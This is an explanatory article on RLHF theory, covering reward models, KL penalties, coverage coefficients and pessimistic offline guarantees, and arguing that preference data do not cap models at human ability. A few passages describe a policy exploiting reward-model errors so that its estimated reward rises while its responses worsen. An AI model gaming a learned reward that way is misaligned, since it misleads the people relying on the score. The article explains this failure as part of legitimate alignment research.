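# Coverage by sampled responses and the limits of human demonstration in RLHF

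## How demonstrations and comparisons are used in training

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model by having people compare responses to the same prompt, so that the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Whether a model trained this way can do better than the people it learns from depends on what those people contribute. They can write responses for the model to learn from or judge responses that something else produced, and the usual training procedure has them do both.

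Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible response. It builds a response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the probability of the whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that turns a situation into a distribution over actions. Here the situation is the prompt, the action is the response, and the policy is the model. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this as a simplified form of the usual reinforcement learning problem, in which a complete episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score, and the response doesn't affect which prompt comes next.

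The standard version of the procedure comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models from the pretrained model GPT-3. OpenAI had used nearly the same steps in an earlier project on summarising Reddit posts. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) reports that project and describes more fully where the comparisons came from.

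### Pretraining and demonstrations

Pretraining teaches the model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. People wrote most of that text for their own purposes, and nobody grades it, because the token that comes next is the right answer. Some of the data now comes from other models. For Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) lists public web text, other public and private datasets, and synthetic data generated by other models.

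A pretrained model learns the habits of both good and bad writers. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) give two examples of why this is a problem. A coding assistant should recognise common programming mistakes but write code like the rare programmer who avoids them. A model should also know about a misconception that half of people hold, without asserting it in half of its answers. In their view, the later stages of training mostly select among things the model can already do.

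The first of those stages uses demonstrations, which are responses that people write for the model to imitate. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors, whom they call labellers, and built a demonstration set covering about 13,000 prompts. Supervised fine-tuning then adjusts the model to give the demonstrated responses higher probability. This stage has no separate judge, since the written text is itself the target.

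Stiennon and colleagues describe two problems with training a model to maximize the likelihood of human demonstrations. The objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from unimportant ones, such as the choice between two synonyms. It also pushes the model to put probability on every demonstration, including the poor ones. A model that met the objective perfectly would write like its demonstrators, across their full range of quality. If training ended here, there would be a good case that the model could not surpass its demonstrators.

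Even at this stage, people no longer have to write the demonstrations. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, begins with about a million instruction examples, which Lambert describes as primarily synthetic, drawn from models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B.

### Comparisons

The next stage starts by sampling two or more responses to a prompt from the fine-tuned model. An evaluator, who was a labeller in the original procedure, then says which is better. That judgment is called a comparison, and whatever produced the responses is called the sampling policy. To speed up the work, Ouyang and colleagues showed each labeller between four and nine responses at once and asked for a ranking. Ranking four responses yields six pairs, and ranking nine yields 36. The dataset covered about 33,000 prompts. Most of the responses came from models that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, and some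 came from models that had also been through reinforcement learning.

Models don't always write all the responses that labellers compare. In the summarisation project, labellers also saw summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. The breakdown that Stiennon and colleagues give for their final training set adds up to about 28,200 pairs, out of 64,700, that put one of these human summaries against a model's. No pair contained two human summaries, so human text made up about 22% of the summaries compared. Some of these pairs were included so that the researchers could check whether labellers' standards were shifting over time, by tracking how often they preferred the human summary to the model's.

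A comparison is a relative judgment. Lambert notes that a model can learn from a label marking one response as less wrong, even if every response is wrong. Comparisons are also noisy. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. In the summarisation project, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time on one subset of the data, and the researchers agreed among themselves 73% of the time. Agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons, between two samples from the same trained model, to about 85% on the easiest.

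Since careful people disagree this often, training treats a preference as a matter of probability. The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for turning scores into chances of winning:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(y₁) − r(y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here y₁ and y₂ are two responses to the same prompt, r is a numerical score called the reward, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the rewards are equal, evaluators choose each response half the time. They choose the response with the higher reward about 73% of the time if the gap is 1, about 88% if it is 2, and about 95% if it is 3. Because r reflects the evaluators' choices, if they reliably prefer a confident mistake to a hesitant but correct answer, the mistake has the higher reward.

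Because the formula gives each response a single score, it rules out circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) states this as a simplifying assumption. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding the same number to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change the predicted preferences, and the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the labellers' demonstrations averaged zero. That average is a reference point for human writing, and the formula doesn't limit how far above it a response can score.

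### The reward model

A reward model is a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns an estimate of r. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a fine-tuned language model by removing its last layer and training it to output a single number. For each comparison, training minimises

−log σ(r̂(preferred) − r̂(rejected))

where r̂ is the network's estimate. Suppose the network puts the preferred response ahead by 1. The loss is then about 0.31. If it has the pair the wrong way round by the same margin, the loss is about 1.31, and training pushes the two scores apart in the right direction. Over many thousands of pairs, the network comes to predict which responses labellers favour, including for responses that no labeller has seen.

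The rest of training depends on how accurately the reward model predicts labellers' choices. To measure this, Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time, and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the choices of the labellers they were trained on 72.4% of the time and those of the remaining group 69.6% of the time. Labellers agreed with each other at close to the same rate, so there was little room to predict individual choices better.

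### Optimising against the reward model

In the last stage, the model being trained writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it in place of a human judge, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring responses more likely. For this stage, InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and about 31,000 prompts with no human labels.

The quantity that training maximises has two terms:

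J(π) = E[r̂(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

In the first term, x is a prompt, y is a response that the current policy π writes, and E means the average over many prompts and responses, so this term is the average score. The second term penalises drift from the starting model π₀, usually the model that supervised fine-tuning produced. KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)) over the responses π writes. It is zero when the two models behave identically, and it grows as π gives more probability to responses that π₀ would seldom write. The number β sets how heavily drift is penalised.

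Stiennon and colleagues trained three summarisation policies from the same starting model against the same reward model, using different values of β, the penalty on divergence from the starting model. Halving β from 0.10 to 0.05 increased the policy's final divergence fivefold, from 3.8 to 19.0. With β at 0.07, the divergence was 9.4.

The KL penalty has two purposes. It keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the policy's outputs close to the sort of text the reward model was trained on. The reward model's scores are unreliable far from that text, so a policy that optimizes for them can raise its estimated reward while its responses get worse.

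The objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work. The best policy reweights the starting model's distribution by reward, giving each response a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r̂(x, y) / β). One extra point of reward multiplies a response's relative probability by about 2.7 when β is 1 and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

Rafailov and colleagues' direct preference optimisation (DPO) rearranges this relation to express the difference in reward between two responses in terms of how much training has raised or lowered each one's probability relative to the starting model. Substituting that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula lets the model learn directly from the comparisons, without a separate reward model or sampling during training.

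### Offline and on-policy data

Comparisons can be collected once before training from a fixed sampling policy (offline data), or repeatedly from the model as it changes during training (on-policy data). *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a dataset that exists before training and one that grows adaptively during training, which it calls online. Practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) applies the term to pairs from the model in training or a recent checkpoint (a saved earlier version), and even to a batch that the researchers generate before training begins. Lambert counts responses as on-policy if they come from the current family of models.

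Many projects fall between the two. Stiennon and colleagues sent large batches of pairs to their labellers, retrained on all the data collected so far, sampled from the newer models, and sent out another batch. Ouyang and colleagues likewise describe collecting more comparisons of responses from the current best policy, then training a new reward model and a new policy.

Even if a project collects its comparisons only once, its model still writes new responses throughout the PPO stage for the reward model to score. Song and colleagues base their analysis on the fact that PPO-style training combines a fixed set of comparisons with fresh samples, whereas DPO in its basic form has only the fixed set. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, therefore treat who produced the text a model learns from as a separate question from whether the dataset is fixed.

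The theory behind the supposed human ceiling concerns fixed sets of comparisons. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves guarantees for this setting. They depend on how well the compared responses represent those of a good policy (coverage) and on discounting responses that the data represent poorly (pessimism).

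### Demonstrators and evaluators

The table shows who writes and what supplies the training signal at each step. DPO replaces the last two steps of the standard procedure once the comparisons have been collected.

| Step | Author of the responses | Source of the signal |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Mostly people, writing for other purposes; some models | The next token of the text |
| Fine-tuning on demonstrations | People; in some recent recipes, other models | The written response itself |
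| Comparing responses | Mainly models, sometimes people | The evaluator's choices |
| Fitting the reward model | Same responses as in the comparisons | The evaluator's choices |
| Optimising against the reward model | The model in training | The reward model's score, minus the drift penalty |
| DPO | Same responses as in the comparisons | The evaluator's choices |

Newer recipes have changed the source of the training signal more than who writes the responses. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, learned largely from problems whose answers a program can check. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) describes a pattern that spread during 2026, in which developers train a set of specialist models, then train one general model to match the relevant specialist's probabilities for each token of the general model's own responses. In both cases, the model in training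 writes the responses, and a program or another model supplies the signal. Anthropic still uses crowd workers to compare responses and select the ones they prefer, among other tasks, though Lambert says that outsiders do not know how developers of the latest models divide the judging between humans and AI.

In training, a person can be a demonstrator, who writes responses for the model to imitate, or an evaluator, who judges responses so that the model learns to write what the evaluator would choose. For InstructGPT, the same team of contractors did both jobs, which makes the roles easy to confuse. In the summarisation project, Reddit users wrote the summaries that the model first imitated, and hired labellers compared summaries. Most of these comparisons involved no human-written summary. The Reddit users still influenced training after the comparisons began, because the model that had learned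 from them wrote many of the compared summaries and was also the starting point from which the penalty measured drift.

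## What coverage measures and whose responses it counts

A reward model's scores are least reliable for responses unlike those in its training data, so the guarantees for fixed sets of comparisons depend on coverage.

### Why scores for rare responses are unreliable

Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, use a multi-armed bandit, a standard model of repeated choice, to explain the problem. Each option gives a random reward around a fixed average, and the learner has only a record of past choices and rewards. The obvious method is to pick the option with the highest average reward in the record. If an option has only a few entries, luck can push its recorded average far above its true average. The method then picks that option, even if the record has plenty of evidence for a better one.

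Comparisons have the same weakness because each label is partly a matter of chance. If the rewards of two responses differ by 1 and the dataset compares them only once, there is a 27% chance that the only label favors the worse response. Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*, prove that one such label can mislead DPO and several of its variants. For datasets of any size, they construct cases with three responses in which the best response is well covered and a poor one appears once. In these cases, the trained policy has a nearly 10% chance of falling short of the best available policy by more than 0.15, on a reward scale from 0 to 1.

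A policy optimised for the highest score tends to produce responses whose scores are too high by accident. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people optimise for it.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has four possible responses. A is ordinary, H is the best an annotator could write, B is better than H, and W is wrong but persuasive. Each has an intended reward r*, the score it deserves by the standard one cares about. The sampling policy is a model that writes both responses in each pair independently, with the probabilities below.

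| Response | Intended reward r* | Probability under the sampling policy | Coverage coefficient for always giving it | Expected pairs, out of 1,000, against a different response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ordinary | 0 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 420 |
| H, best an annotator could write | 1 | 0.15 | 6.7 | 255 |
| B, better than that | 2 | 0.05 | 20 | 95 |
| W, wrong but persuasive | −1 | 0.10 | 10 | 180 |

The coverage coefficient is a number for how poorly the sampling policy μ covers a comparator policy π, the policy against which one wants to measure the result of training. In its simplest form it is the largest ratio between the two policies' probabilities for the same response:

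C(π) = max over x and y of π(y|x) / μ(y|x)

A policy that always gives B has a coefficient of 1 / 0.05 = 20, and one that always gives H has a coefficient of 1 / 0.15, or about 6.7. A policy that gives H and B equally often has a coefficient of 10, since its largest ratio is 0.5 / 0.05. The lowest possible coefficient is 1, which occurs when the comparator is the sampling policy itself.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a closely related measure, the number of responses one must sample, on average, before the best one appears. Here that number is also 20. The paper averages it over prompts, whereas the coefficient is the value for the worst prompt.

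The last column shows how much evidence there is about each response. Of the 95 pairs that compare B with another response, about 70 compare it with A, 15 with H and 10 with W. If the labels follow the intended reward, B wins about 82 of them. The remaining chance of error depends mostly on the number of such pairs, which the coverage coefficient tracks.

### Pessimism

Pessimism means scoring each policy by its lowest plausible value given the data, then choosing the policy with the highest score. For a single prompt, this means putting a lower bound on each response's reward and choosing the response with the highest bound.

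Comparisons measure only differences in reward, so we can set A's reward to zero. In 1,000 pairs, the 70 direct comparisons between B and A estimate B's advantage over A, which is 2, with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of about 0.37. The 210 comparisons between H and A estimate H's advantage, which is 1, with a standard error of about 0.16. If the estimates equal the true values and the lower bound is two standard errors below each estimate, the bounds are about 1.26 for B and 0.69 for H, so the pessimistic choice is B.

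With only 150 pairs, the standard errors grow to about 0.95 for B and 0.40 for H. The bounds fall to about 0.10 for B and 0.20 for H, so the pessimistic choice is now H. B still has the higher estimate, but too little evidence supports it.

A short argument shows what this caution achieves. Write R(y) for the true reward of a response and R⁻(y) for its lower bound, and let ŷ be the chosen response. If the bounds are valid, the true reward of ŷ is at least R⁻(ŷ). Since ŷ has the highest bound, R⁻(ŷ) is at least R⁻(y) for any other response y. It follows that

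R(y) − R(ŷ) ≤ R(y) − R⁻(y)

The loss relative to y is therefore no greater than the amount by which the bound underestimates y, and errors about other responses don't affect this limit. But a method that relies on the estimates themselves can choose badly because of a large error about any response, so its guarantee needs good coverage of every policy it might choose.

The 150-pair case shows that pessimism can pass over a good response that has little evidence behind it. Rashidinejad and Tian describe a related problem, in which a model already favours such a response but training makes the model worse because the response may lose its few comparisons by chance. Standard pessimistic methods don't protect against this, because they are guaranteed only to perform comparably to the best policy that the data cover.

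### The guarantee

A real dataset has far too many prompts and responses to estimate each reward separately. Zhu and colleagues therefore assume that rewards depend on a limited number of shared features:

r(x, y) = θ · φ(x, y)

Here φ(x, y) is a list of d numbers, called features, that describe the prompt and response, θ is a list of d weights, and the dot means multiplying the two lists item by item and adding up the results. The features might come from a pretrained language model with its last layer removed, and they stay fixed while the method learns the weights. The evaluator's choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula with the true weights, θ*.

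Each comparison gives information about the difference between two lists of features. For the i-th of n comparisons, call this difference zᵢ = φ(xᵢ, yᵢ) − φ(xᵢ, yᵢ′), where yᵢ and yᵢ′ are the two responses. Zhu and colleagues summarise the differences in a covariance matrix:

Σ = (1/n) · (z₁z₁ᵀ + z₂z₂ᵀ + … + zₙzₙᵀ)

Σ is large in directions where the compared responses often differ, and zero in directions where they never do. If every pair differs in politeness but not in accuracy, the labels can determine the weight on politeness but provide no evidence about the weight on accuracy.

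The method then has three steps:

1. Find the weights θ̂ that best fit the labels, by minimising the same loss that trains an ordinary reward model.
2. Form a confidence set of all the weights close enough to θ̂ to remain plausible. The set is narrow in directions where Σ is large and wide where it is small.
3. Give each policy its lowest average reward over the weights in the set, measured relative to a reference point v, and choose the policy π̂ for which this value is highest.

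Let J(π) be a policy's true average reward, φ̄(π) its average feature list over prompts, and π* the optimal policy. In their Theorem 3.2, Zhu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ c · √( (d + log(1/δ)) / (γ²n) + λM² ) · ‖ (Σ + λI)^(−1/2) (φ̄(π*) − v) ‖

The double bars mean the length of a vector. The table explains the remaining symbols and what determines each one.

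| Symbol | Meaning | What determines it |
|---|---|---|
| c | A constant that is the same for every problem | The proof |
| d | Number of features | The pretrained model |
| n | Number of comparisons | The size of the dataset |
| δ | Permitted chance that the bound fails | Whoever applies the theorem |
| γ | A number of at most 1/4 that shrinks as the range of possible rewards widens | Limits on the features and weights |
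| M | The greatest length allowed for θ | An assumption about the reward |
| λ | A small positive number that, multiplied by the identity matrix I, makes the matrix invertible | Whoever applies the theorem |
| Σ | Covariance of the feature differences | The prompts and the compared responses |
| φ̄(π*) | Average features of the optimal policy's responses | The policy used for comparison |
| v | Reference point in the space of features | Whoever applies the theorem |

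The square root measures how precisely the data determine the weights overall. If λ is proportional to 1/n, as Zhu and colleagues suggest, quadrupling the number of comparisons halves it. The last factor measures coverage. It is small if the optimal policy's average features, relative to v, lie in directions where the compared responses often differed, and large if the responses rarely differed in those directions.

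The reference point v is necessary because comparisons don't measure the reward of a response on its own. Zhu and colleagues give the example of two responses with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). Comparing them can't reveal the weight on the first feature, so the coverage factor can become arbitrarily large if v is zero. If v is (1, 0), the first feature cancels and the problem disappears. They suggest setting v to the most common feature list in the data.

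The proof follows the argument for a single prompt. The confidence set contains the true weights with high probability, so a policy's worst-case value is at most its true value, both measured relative to v. The chosen policy has the highest worst-case value. Its loss therefore can't exceed the gap between π*'s true and worst-case values, which the right-hand side bounds.

Zhu and colleagues remark that π* need not be optimal, because the guarantee still holds if any reference policy replaces it on both sides. In the worked example, the reference policy could be "always H" or "always B". Each choice gives a minimum for the learned policy's performance, equal to the reference policy's reward minus an error that depends on how well the data cover that policy. The learned policy's performance is at least the highest of these minimums.

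Uehara and Sun had already proved a guarantee of this kind for sequences of decisions with numerical rewards in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage* (2021). Their method competes with any policy the data cover, optimal or not. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues extended the comparison-based result to more general reward functions, including neural networks, in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They also subtract a reference term, for the same reason as Zhu and colleagues.

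The theorem's coverage factor is closely related to the simple ratio in the worked example. Suppose that each of the four responses has its own feature and that v is the sampling policy's average feature list. For a policy that always gives the same response, the square of the factor then approaches (C − 1)/2 as the dataset grows, where C is the coverage coefficient. That limit is 9.5 for "always B" and about 2.8 for "always H". The bound on the loss is therefore about 1.8 times as large for "always B" as for "always H", and "always B" would need about 3.4 times as many comparisons to reach the same bound.

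### When greedy optimisation fails

A greedy policy picks the response with the highest estimated reward, without accounting for uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues show how badly this policy can perform by constructing a case with one prompt, four responses, and true weights of (−1, 0.1, 0.9).

| Response | Features | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ | (1, 1, 0) | −0.9 |
| y₂ | (1, 0, 0) | −1 |
| y₃ | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
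| y₄ | (0, 1, 0) | 0.1 |

Of the n comparisons, n − 1 are between y₁ and y₂, and one is between y₂ and y₃. Only the comparison between y₂ and y₃ affects the first weight. The worse response, y₂, wins it about 27% of the time, and when it does, the best-fitting first weight is positive instead of −1. The greedy policy then chooses y₁ or y₂ and loses at least 1 relative to y₄. Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy policy's expected loss is at least 0.1 for every n above 1.

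The pessimistic policy avoids this mistake. As long as the confidence set contains the true weights, the worst-case reward is at most −1 for y₂ and at most −0.9 for y₁. The reward of y₃ is 0 whatever the weights are. The reward of y₄ equals the second weight, which the many comparisons between y₁ and y₂ estimate accurately. The policy therefore chooses y₃ or y₄, and the bound on its loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

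More data doesn't help the greedy policy because the example allows only one comparison of y₂ with y₃, however large the dataset becomes. If a fixed share of the pairs had compared these two responses, the greedy policy would eventually have learned the right weight too.

The greedy policy in this example can also move any distance from the starting model, whereas RLHF penalises that movement. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) show in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* that the estimates can be used as they are when there is a KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the best policy under the penalty can't raise or lower any response's probability by more than a factor of e^(1/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. Their result for fixed datasets still requires the data to cover the policy used for comparison.

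Wu and colleagues' method does without pessimism, but its error bound contains the same factor, which grows exponentially as the penalty weakens. Ji, Di and colleagues (2026), in *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization*, analyse a pessimistic method that avoids this factor. They study numerical rewards instead of comparisons. Their method lowers each reward estimate by an amount proportional to 1/√N, where N is the number of times the response appears in the data for that prompt. They prove upper and lower bounds on the error that match up to logarithmic factors. Both bounds grow with the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy, so poor coverage makes the problem harder for any algorithm.

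A penalty on drift from the starting model also works less well if a different model wrote the compared responses, because staying close to the starting model then doesn't mean staying close to the data. Rashidinejad and Tian, whose analysis allows for data collected from other models, give a three-response example in which methods with such a penalty still fail.

Song and colleagues find that the coverage required also depends on how training uses the comparisons. They prove that DPO needs data that covers every possible policy, while for PPO-style training it is enough to cover the policies within a limited KL divergence of the starting model. Less coverage is enough for PPO-style training because its fresh samples let it measure the policy's drift directly.

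In practice, developers can only approximate pessimism. Zhu and colleagues note that their algorithm may not run directly on a neural-network reward model and see InstructGPT's drift penalty as a practical substitute. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* describes another approach, which is to train several reward models and use either their lowest score or their average score minus a multiple of the variance.

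### Whose responses count

Zhu and colleagues let the compared responses come from any joint distribution, so the two responses in a pair may have different authors, and one may depend on the other. The theorem has no term for who wrote a response or whether a person could have written it. Authorship matters only because authors differ in which responses they write and how often.

The sampling policy may therefore be a mixture of people and models, as it was in the Reddit summarisation project. The human-written summaries count towards coverage in the same way as the model-written ones.

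If annotators had written all the responses in the worked example, B would have probability 0, because by assumption none of them could write it, and the coverage coefficient for "always B" would be infinite. No pair would contain B, and if the responses had no features in common, the labels would be equally consistent with any reward for B. The guarantee could still be useful for "always H", whose coefficient would fall from 6.7 to 2 if annotators wrote H half the time.

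When the model is the sampling policy, B makes up 5% of the responses and its coefficient is 20. The annotator who couldn't have written B now only has to recognise that it is better than the alternatives.

In the theorem, people provide the labels. Zhu and colleagues describe the reward defined by θ* as the ground-truth reward provided by a human. J measures performance by that reward, which may differ from the intended one. The labels determine θ̂ and thus which policy the method chooses, but they don't affect Σ, which depends only on the prompts and the compared responses.

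### Coverage and support

A sampling policy supports a response if it gives the response any probability above zero. Support is a much weaker condition than coverage. A language model ordinarily supports almost every response, including ones it will never produce in practice.

If the sampling policy gave B a probability of one in a million instead of 0.05, B would still be in its support, but the coverage coefficient for "always B" would be a million. A dataset of 1,000 pairs, or 2,000 responses, would have about a 0.2% chance of containing B at all. The guarantee would still formally apply, but it would allow too much error to be useful.

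A limit on KL divergence doesn't close this gap. Song and colleagues point out that a finite divergence between a policy and the reference model keeps the ratio of their probabilities finite, but that ratio can still be exponentially large. By their calculation, a policy with a divergence of 2 that gives some response a probability of 0.25 may give it about 3,000 times the reference model's probability. They therefore assume separately that the ratio is reasonably small.

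Shared features can extend coverage to responses that the sampling policy never produced. In Zhu and colleagues' four-response example, the best response, y₄, appears in no comparison, but its features equal the difference between those of y₁ and y₂.

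## Why coverage does not imply a human ceiling

The coverage guarantee can look like a proof that RLHF cannot take a model past human performance. The argument has four steps:

1. A method that learns from a fixed set of comparisons has a guarantee only against policies that the data cover.
2. Preference data are human data.
3. Human data contain only what people can do.
4. The guarantee therefore stops at human ability.

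The first step summarizes the theory fairly, except that it leaves out cases where shared features extend coverage to responses missing from the data. The argument's mistake is using "human data" to mean human judgments in the second step and human-written responses in the third.

### Two meanings of "human data"

The argument needs a single meaning of "human data" that makes both statements true. For standard RLHF, neither meaning does.

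| Meaning of "human data" | "Preference data are human data" | "Human data contain only what people can do" |
|---|---|---|
| Judgments that people made | True | False, since people can judge responses that they didn't write |
| Responses that people wrote | Mostly false, since models write most of the responses | True, apart from lucky exceptions |

In the worked example, the annotator contributes only the label, so the coefficient for "always B" would be 20 regardless of the annotator's skill.

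The annotator's skill at judging responses still matters. If annotators reliably prefer H to B, training will favour H, however many times B appears in the data. Better coverage doesn't remove this limit on human judgment.

The conclusion also limits only what the theory can guarantee, because the theorem sets a minimum for the learned policy's performance but no maximum. In the worked example with 150 pairs, the pessimistic method chose H, but a method that simply took the highest estimate would have chosen B and done better than the theory could guarantee.

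### When people did write the responses

A defender of the argument can restrict it to datasets in which people wrote every response. "Human data" then means the same thing throughout.

The defender can answer the point about minimums by noting that if a response never appears in the data, and nothing connects it to responses that do, the labels give no information about its reward. Any method that chooses it is guessing. Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove a limit of this kind for a single situation with several possible actions and numerical rewards. When the optimal policy's coverage coefficient, C*, is at least 2, every method has some problem on which it loses an amount proportional to √(C*/N), where N is the number of records. With 1,000 records, √(C*/N) is about 0.14 if C* is 20 and 1 if C* is 1,000.

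So the repaired argument does establish something, but the limit that remains is higher than the ability of any one annotator.

One reason is that datasets usually have many authors. Suppose one source supplies a share s of the responses to every prompt. The whole pool then gives each response at least s times the probability that this source gives it, so for any policy π

C_pool(π) ≤ C_source(π) / s

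If ten people contribute equally, each person's share s is 0.1. A policy could answer each prompt as the person best at that kind of prompt would. Its coefficient is at most 10, even if a different person is best each time and nobody performs that well on every kind of prompt. The guarantee applies to this policy, and the comparisons provide the information about whom to follow on each kind of prompt.

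The guarantee can also apply to a policy that consistently matches a person's best work. If someone writes an excellent response once in 20 attempts, a policy that always writes such a response has a coverage coefficient of about 20 relative to that person's writing. With enough comparisons, a model could learn to write excellent responses every time.

The same inequality shows that including human-written responses doesn't lower a mixed dataset to human level. In the Reddit summarisation project, people wrote about 22% of the compared summaries. If that share had been the same for every post, adding the human summaries to the models' samples would have raised any policy's coefficient by a factor of at most 1/0.78, or about 1.3. A policy that wrote like the Reddit users would have had a coefficient of at most about 4.5.

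Finally, the lower bound describes the worst case, in which the reward of one action gives no information about the reward of another. Written responses often share qualities, so the reward of one can help predict the reward of another. A reward model that has learned from human essays to score accuracy highly can give its highest score to an essay more accurate than any in the data. That score is an extrapolation and may be wrong, but the fact that humans wrote the data doesn't by itself rule it out.

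### Where coverage and demonstration coincide

The mistaken argument is nearly correct in parts of offline reinforcement learning, which means learning from fixed records of behaviour. In healthcare and autonomous driving, for example, the records may show what doctors prescribed or how drivers steered, so the people who supplied the data also performed the behaviour.

Rashidinejad and colleagues place datasets on a range from expert data to data with uniform coverage. Expert data is collected by following an expert's policy, and methods that imitate the expert work well on it. One such method is behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning of the expert's actions. Data with uniform coverage includes every action in every situation, even actions that no satisfactory policy would take.

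C* measures where a dataset falls on this range. It equals 1 when the optimal policy produced the data, and it grows as the data contain less of what that policy would do. The same definition works for any other policy, so if an ordinary expert produced all the data, the coefficient for that expert is 1.

When all the data come from an expert, the policy they cover is the one that produced them. A record of one driver's journeys covers that driver's policy perfectly, but it may contain few of the manoeuvres that a better driver would make. Someone who learned the theory from this case could reasonably expect coverage to extend no further than the demonstrator's own policy.

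The closest of the paper's settings to RLHF is the contextual bandit, in which each situation calls for one action and brings one reward. With S possible situations, and leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the loss relative to the optimal policy is at most

√( S(C* − 1) / N ) + S / N

The paper proves a lower bound of the same form. When C* is 1, the first term vanishes and doubling the data halves the loss. Halving the loss takes about four times as much data when C* is well above 1, because the first term then dominates. With 100 situations and 10,000 records, the expression is 0.01 at C* = 1, about 0.08 at C* = 1.5 and about 0.45 at C* = 20.

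Expert data make it easy to match the expert. A language model's samples are less efficient for matching any one good policy, but they vary widely in quality and include some responses that a human expert might never write.

### Who wrote the responses in preference datasets

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), an early OpenAI project, models already wrote the responses being compared. The reward model learned from pairs sampled from a single policy. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took most of their prompts from customers of OpenAI's developer API and had labellers write the others. Labellers then ranked answers that models had written.

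Anthropic divided the work similarly. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes crowdworkers who wrote a message, saw two model responses, chose one and continued the conversation from there. When testing for harmful behaviour, they chose the more harmful response.

Anthropic's sampling policy changed during the project. About 86,000 comparisons used responses from a model that hadn't yet been trained on human feedback. Another 54,000 used responses that a preference model had selected, usually from 16 candidates. The last 22,000 included responses from models trained with RLHF, which Anthropic updated roughly every week.

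In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a web browser. They collected about 21,500 comparisons, which they describe as pairs of model-generated answers, but they say in the notes on their released dataset that either the model or a human may have written an answer. This is probably because they also compared the model's answers with their demonstrators' and reused evaluation data for training.

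Visitors to the public website Chatbot Arena write a prompt and vote on two anonymous answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 240,000 votes. The platform chooses which two models answer, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains. *DSArena* (2026) extends the format to AI agents that carry out a whole data analysis, so its users compare finished reports. Both sites exist mainly to evaluate models, but their votes have the same form as training comparisons.

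In *UltraFeedback* (2023), even the judgments come from a model. GPT-4 scores four completions for each prompt.

Other datasets consist of human writing. Stanford Human Preferences contains 385,000 preferences between Reddit comments. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), a comment counts as preferred if it has a higher score than one posted earlier. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), researchers trained preference models on public data from websites, including the question-and-answer network Stack Exchange, before fine-tuning them on smaller sets of human feedback.

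OpenAssistant asked volunteers to write both sides of a conversation. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Köpf, Kilcher and colleagues, 2023) reports 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers.

| Dataset | Who wrote the compared responses | Who or what judged them |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Models | Hired labellers |
| WebGPT | Models, with some human answers in the released data | Hired labellers |
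| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Models | Crowdworkers |
| Reddit summaries | Models, with about 22% from Reddit users | Hired labellers |
| Chatbot Arena | Models | Website visitors |
| DSArena | AI agents | Website users |
| UltraFeedback | Models | GPT-4 |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Reddit users, through votes |
| Stack Exchange | Website users | Website users, through votes |
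| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | Volunteers |

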